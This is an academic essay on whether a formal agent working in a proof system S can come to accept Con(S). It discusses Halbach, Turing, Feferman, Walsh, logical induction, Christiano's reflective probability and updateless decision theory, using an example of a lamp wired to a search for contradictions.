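Walter Dean objected in 2015 that some people's reasons for accepting a system, though coherent, give them no reason to accept anything the system does not prove. He calls such a system epistemically stable. On William Tait's account, a finitist accepts each theorem of PRA when he sees its proof, but to think "everything PRA proves is true", he would need the general idea of a function that PRA can define, which is not finitary. Daniel Isaacson similarly thinks that PA captures what one can see to be true just by understanding the whole numbers, and that recognising Con(PA) as true takes further concepts.

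A program that acts only on proofs in S is an even clearer case than Dean's, since nothing in its code requires it to accept Con(S). Its designers may be committed to accepting Con(S), but they would have to write it into the program as an axiom.

Dean states the thesis only for ω-consistent systems, which excludes PA + ¬Con(PA). Halbach rejects restrictions of this kind because a person must be able to tell whether the thesis applies to her system. An agent can check mechanically that S contains PA, but not that S is ω-consistent. If it could establish ω-consistency, it would already know that S is consistent.

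### Committed to too much

Halbach also presents what he calls the overthinking objection. If the thesis is right, a person who accepts a reasonable system may thereby commit herself to every sentence. His main example starts with PA and a truth predicate that also applies to sentences about truth. Under its axioms, ¬φ is true exactly when φ is not, and similar conditions hold for "and" and "for all". This system proves that the rules of logic preserve truth, and it proves no arithmetical sentence that PA doesn't prove.

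Suppose each further level adds the statement that all theorems of the previous level are true. Every finite level proves only true arithmetical sentences, and so does the system that combines them all. An agent using the combined system would make no mistake about the lamp. But the combined system is ω-inconsistent, and adding the statement that it is sound produces a contradiction. So after infinitely many harmless steps, following the thesis once more would let the agent prove that cutting the cable works.

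The unrestricted truth predicate might be causing the inconsistency, so Halbach gives a second example with an infinite series of truth predicates, each of which applies only to sentences that use later ones. This system's arithmetical theorems are also all true, but adding its uniform soundness schema makes it inconsistent.

The objection doesn't affect PA itself. If PA is sound, its soundness schema consists of true sentences about whole numbers, so the enlarged system is also sound, and the same holds at the next level. The objection applies to systems with extra vocabulary, where true arithmetical theorems don't guarantee that the enlarged system is sound. Halbach admits that his examples could be called unreasonable, and he is still looking for a natural system that becomes inconsistent only after many such steps. He suspects that "implicit commitment is a delusion". On his account,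 people quickly assume a structure that satisfies the axioms, or a theory of truth, put together an informal soundness proof, and forget what they assumed. This seems to be how people usually come to believe Con(PA), but anyone willing to defend the extra assumptions can still reasonably hold that belief.

### Repeating the step

In 1939 Alan Turing studied repeating the step from S to S + Con(S). Let PA₀ be PA and let PAₙ₊₁ be PAₙ + Con(PAₙ). PA_ω combines all these systems, PA_{ω+1} adds Con(PA_ω), and so on through larger ordinals. Turing proved that every true Π1 sentence is a theorem at level ω + 1, under a suitable description of that level. In 1962 Feferman proved that adding the uniform soundness schema at each step, instead of Con, makes every true sentence of arithmetic a theorem at some level below ω^(ω^(ω+1)).

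It sounds as if an agent could settle Goldbach's conjecture by adding a few consistency statements. Turing's trick shows why this doesn't work. Write a program that lists the axioms of a theory U, starting with those of PA. At step n it checks the first n even numbers greater than 2. If each is a sum of two primes, it adds Con(PAₙ). If it finds a counterexample, it adds Con(U), which refers to the program's own list. One can write such a program by the substitution that gave Gödel's sentence G. If the conjecture is true, the program never adds Con(U), so U is just PA_ω, and U + Con(U) is a way of describing level ω + 1. This theory proves the conjecture:

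1. Suppose the conjecture is false. Then the program finds a counterexample, and Con(U) is an axiom of U.
2. U therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent.
3. This contradicts the axiom Con(U), so the conjecture is true.

The proof uses nothing specific to prime numbers. It would work for any Π1 sentence, including a false one, in which case U + Con(U) would be inconsistent. Before trusting the proof, an agent has to know that U is PA_ω, which requires knowing that the program never finds a counterexample. The choice of description therefore already assumes the answer. A program that adds Con(PAₙ) at every step without checking for counterexamples describes the same level but doesn't provide this shortcut.

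Walsh (2020), in *Reflection Principles and Ordinal Analysis*, describes the same problem for consistency proofs like Gentzen's. For any reasonable theory T, PRA plus induction along some description of an ordinal proves Con(T). But one can build the truth of Con(T) into the description, and then nobody could recognise that the induction is valid without already knowing that T is consistent.

The usual remedy is to allow a level only after an earlier level has proved that the description of its ordinal is a well-ordering, with no infinite descent. An agent that follows this rule can use U only after it has proved Goldbach's conjecture. Halbach notes that an agent starting from PA can still reach at least every level below ε₀. How much further it gets depends on what it adds at each step, and a truth predicate takes it much further than the uniform schema. If PA is sound, so is every level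 the agent reaches. The rule guards against bad descriptions of ordinals, but it cannot correct a false axiom in the starting theory.

### Why the step is Con(S)

An agent might hope to take a smaller and safer step than adding Con(S), such as adding the Rosser sentence R for S. Con(S) implies R, but S + R does not prove Con(S) if S is consistent.

Walsh shows that no computable, monotone rule for strengthening finitely axiomatised theories always takes such a step. A rule is monotone if, whenever one theory implies another, the strengthened version of the first implies the strengthened version of the second. In the limit, as theories get stronger, every such rule either adds nothing or adds at least as much as Con(S). Adding a Rosser sentence does neither, so that rule cannot be monotone. It depends on accidents such as which of two proofs has the smaller code. A companion result shows that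 if a monotone rule never adds more than some fixed number of repetitions of Con, where the number may be an infinite ordinal, then it must somewhere agree exactly with a repetition of Con.

This helps to explain why consistency statements often appear when logicians compare theories. It also counts against the rule that adds ¬Con(S) to each theory S. That rule is not monotone, because an inconsistency in ZFC would not imply one in PA. But the rule that adds the fixed sentence ¬Con(PA) to every theory is monotone, and it would leave the lamp dark. Walsh's theorem concerns how much a rule strengthens a theory, not whether the sentence it adds is true.

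### Evidence from use and agreement

Mathematicians have worked with PA and ZFC for about a century without finding a contradiction. This is good evidence that neither has a contradiction with a short proof, and some evidence that both are consistent. It is equally good evidence that PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent, since PRA proves that this system is consistent if PA is. A long record without contradictions therefore supports a system's theorems that something never happens, such as a controller opening both valves, but not its theorems that something eventually happens, such as a lamp coming on.

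Performance tests have a similar limitation. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), a coding agent that rewrites its own code, uses benchmark tests in place of the original Gödel machine's proofs. Such tests can show whether a lamp comes on within a time limit, but not whether it ever will.

Agreement between strong theories is better evidence of truth. Set theorists have extended ZFC with large cardinals, with axioms of determinacy, which state that one player has a winning strategy in certain infinite games, and with axioms suggested by forcing. These theories come from different ideas about sets, and some contradict each other. But Walsh explains that among the natural ones, theories of greater consistency strength keep the arithmetical theorems of the weaker ones. Steel finds "no divergence at the arithmetic level" in any natural way of increasing consistency strength that set theorists know.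 From the level of infinitely many Woodin cardinals upwards, far beyond an inaccessible cardinal, the agreement extends to statements about the real numbers.

This evidence counts against PA + ¬Con(PA), because the natural theories stronger than PA prove that PA is consistent, so it bears on the lamp as well as the valves. But it is weaker than it looks, for three reasons. First, the theories are not independent evidence, since nearly all of them contain ZFC and would inherit any false arithmetical theorem ZFC proves. Second, "natural" is as vague here as in Steel's conjecture, and Walsh allows that the pattern could be an illusion caused by having too few examples. Third, ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) contradicts the others about arithmetic but isn't counted as an exception, because set theorists regard it as artificial.

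The same vagueness affects rules for choosing axioms. Penelope Maddy recommends preferring axioms that let set theory interpret more theories. For extensions of ZFC, this usually means preferring greater consistency strength. The rule favours the claim that an inaccessible cardinal exists over the claim that none do, because the second claim adds no strength. But Walsh points out that for some sentences φ, both φ and ¬φ add strength, so an agent that followed the rule mechanically would contradict itself. The known examples are artificial and a set theorist would ignore them, but a program would need a definition that excludes them.

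### Putting a probability on consistency

An agent could use all this evidence to assign a high probability to S being consistent. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs, so the agent needs a theory of uncertainty about logical statements. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, provides one.

A logical inductor is a program that assigns probabilities to sentences and revises them every day while a prover works through the theorems of some theory. One can think of the probabilities as prices, where a share in φ pays one dollar if φ is true. By definition, no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk. It follows that if an efficient program lists a series of theorems, the inductor's probability for the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the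 prover will take far longer than n days to reach that theorem.

Belief in bounded consistency follows if the inductor works with PA, T is a consistent theory whose axioms a program can recognise, and f is a computable function.

1. For each n, PA proves by brute force that T has no contradiction of at most f(n) symbols.
2. An efficient program can write down the nth of these statements, since it only has to mention f(n) and does not have to calculate it.
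3. So the inductor's probability for the nth statement on day n approaches 1.

T may be much stronger than PA. If ZFC with an inaccessible cardinal is consistent, an inductor that works with PA learns to expect no contradiction in that theory up to any length that a program can calculate in this way. This gives an agent assurance about a stronger successor that short proofs probably cannot provide, but only as a probability. The assurance also applies only in the long run, because the theorem gives no bound on how many days the inductor needs. An inductor whose beliefs were completely ruined on the 23rd day could still satisfy the definition.

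Con(T) without a length limit is different, because the inductor's probability for a sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes settles strictly between 0 and 1. The proof uses a trader who spends 50 cents on a share when the price falls below 1/2, 25 cents on another when it falls below 1/4, and so on. If the price went to 0, this trader would collect any number of shares for at most a dollar in total, and the prover would never rule out that each pays a dollar. So the price stays above some positive number. The same reasoning for the negation keeps it below 1.

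In the lamp example, suppose that light has a utility of 100, using the ordinary switch subtracts 2, and wiring the lamp to a search for a contradiction in PA subtracts 1. Let p be the agent's probability that PA is inconsistent. The switch then has an expected utility of 98 and the wiring has 100p − 1, so the agent prefers the wiring only if p is above 0.99. We expect a sensible agent to have a much smaller p, but the theorems guarantee only that p ends up below 1. The inductor's probabilities are also calibrated in the sense that about 80% of the sentences it rates at 80% are true, provided that this frequency converges. But the calibration guarantee covers only sentences that the underlying theory can decide, and if PA is Σ1-sound, it cannot decide its own consistency.

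Conditioning an inductor for PA on ¬Con(PA) gives a logical inductor for PA + ¬Con(PA). It has all the same guarantees, yet it becomes certain that the lamp will come on. If the lamp has a deadline that a program can calculate, the new inductor avoids this mistake in the long run, because it too learns that PA has no contradiction up to any such length. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes an inductor's trust in its own prover as finitary and slightly weaker than trust in everything the prover might derive. An inductor also doesn't expect its future probabilities to be wrong, on balance, in any particular direction. This is a form of trust in its later self, but that later self works with the same theory.

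### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Yudkowsky announced work toward an agent that can describe its own probabilities without contradiction. The agent assigns each sentence φ a probability P(φ), and its language contains a symbol for P. Under Christiano's principle, whenever P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, the agent is certain that it does.

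The obvious problem is a sentence W that states "P(W) is less than 30%". If the agent knew its probabilities exactly, it would be certain of W when P(W) was below 0.3, which would make P(W) equal 1, and certain that W was false otherwise, which would make P(W) equal 0. Christiano's principle avoids this contradiction by letting the agent be slightly uncertain about its own probabilities. P(W) is 0.3, and the agent is certain that P(W) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, or within any narrower range around 0.3, but it assigns a 30% chance to P(W) being slightly below 0.3. Christiano compared this with ordinary programming, where programmers never rely on two decimal numbers being exactly equal.

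A fixed-point theorem shows that such a P exists but gives no way to calculate it. An agent that uses such a P can also make strange decisions, as a commenter on the post showed. Let G be the sentence "P(G) is below 0.1". Option A pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, and option B pays 5. Since P(G) is 0.1, A appears to be worth 9. But some P that satisfies the principle makes the agent certain that it will choose B, and gives G a probability above one half conditional on the agent choosing A. A then appears to be worth less than 5, so the agent chooses B, as it expected.

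An agent's accurate knowledge of its own beliefs is no evidence that they are true. The theorem shows that for any consistent theory, there is a P that gives all its axioms probability 1. If the theory is PA + ¬Con(PA), the agent will know its own probabilities almost exactly while being certain that a dark lamp will come on.

### Trust that can be withdrawn

Walsh values Gentzen's proof because it explains why PA is consistent, whether or not it convinces a sceptic. An explanation might also be less than a proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes the goal of a program that takes a sentence and a set of informal arguments and returns a probability, which may change when someone supplies another argument. In the paper's main example, a number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. Treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as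 independent gives an estimate of about N/(ln N)² twin primes up to N, and so infinitely many in total. A reason to think the two events are related would change the estimate.

The same reasoning seems to show that ZFC is inconsistent. There are infinitely many possible proofs, and if each had an independent chance of ending in a contradiction, one of them almost certainly would. Someone who thinks ZFC is consistent therefore needs to argue that it is an exception. Christiano and colleagues consider two such arguments. One is that the axioms describe sets built up in stages, which gives the axioms a structure that random ones lack. This argument also needs the stages to go on long enough. The existence of an inaccessible cardinal would be enough to ensure that, but they say they have no idea whether it is plausible by these standards.

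Their other argument relies on self-trust. Suppose the program treats the discovery that there is a good argument for φ as itself a reason to believe φ. Then:

1. For any finite set of ZFC's axioms, ZFC proves that the set is consistent, and ZFC can prove this general fact about itself.
2. So for every finite set of axioms, the program knows that there is an argument for its consistency, and considers the set almost certainly consistent.
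3. There are only countably many finite sets, so the program considers it almost certain that all of them are consistent.
4. A contradiction would use only finitely many axioms, so ZFC is almost certainly consistent.

A proof-based agent cannot take step 2, because it would need the soundness schema. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to block the program, since a reason for φ that further arguments can defeat does not require assigning a high probability to "if there is an argument for φ, then φ". This is the most direct answer anyone has offered to how an agent in S could come to accept Con(S), but it is also the least developed. No known program has all the basic properties the paper asks for, and the paper calls this part speculation and advises most readers to skip it.

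Self-trust of this kind would extend to the lamp, because an argument that some argument shows the lamp will come on would count as a reason to think it will. But this self-trust takes the agent's axioms for granted. PA + ¬Con(PA) also proves the consistency of each finite set of its own axioms, so a program that started from it would find the same argument for Con(PA), but would disregard it because ¬Con(PA) is one of its axioms.

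### Agents that see no reason to change

Demski and colleagues ask when an agent that maximises expected utility would want to modify itself. Their agents use updateless decision theory (UDT), which recommends whatever action the agent would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything about its situation. One version, UDT 1.1, starts by choosing a policy that gives a response to every possible observation. If utility depends only on the agent's behaviour and not on its internal workings, some policy without self-modification is at least as good as any policy with it. The proof takes two lines, but the agent doesn't trust its later self in any interesting sense, because it has already made all of that self's decisions.

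UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, which is more realistic and less reliable. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, and gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice will be red with probability q, pressing red has an expected value of $5q and pressing green $10(1 − q), so it presses red whenever q is above 2/3. It would do better if it could rewrite itself as UDT 1.1.

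To show that UDT 1.0 does not prefer to modify itself, Demski and colleagues have to exclude such cases. Their best theorem makes five assumptions:

- A self-modification fixes a single response to some other observation, and does not force any further modification.
- Making the modification has the same expected utility as the same outward behaviour together with the response it would have forced.
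- The agent knows that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know which actions this will lead to.
- The agent is certain that the response it will choose on its own is also the best one in combination with its best present action.
- The agent expects this response to turn out at least as well as the best specific response it could name now.

Forcing a response therefore cannot be better than leaving the choice open, so the agent has no reason to modify itself. It can conclude this without a soundness schema and without predicting what it will do. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the last assumption is strong, and compare it to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is. The theorem thus assumes much of the trust it was meant to explain.

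The theorem also covers only modifications to what the agent does, whereas a move from PA to PA + Con(PA) changes what it believes. All the expected utilities come from the agent's own probabilities, so an agent that was certain of ¬Con(PA) could meet all five assumptions, wire the lamp to the search, and see no reason to change. For agents with limited computing power, Demski and colleagues propose starting from logical induction, but point out that a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. An updateless agent acts on the commitments that its earliest beliefs recommend, so a bad belief about consistency could go on guiding it long after the inductor had corrected that belief.
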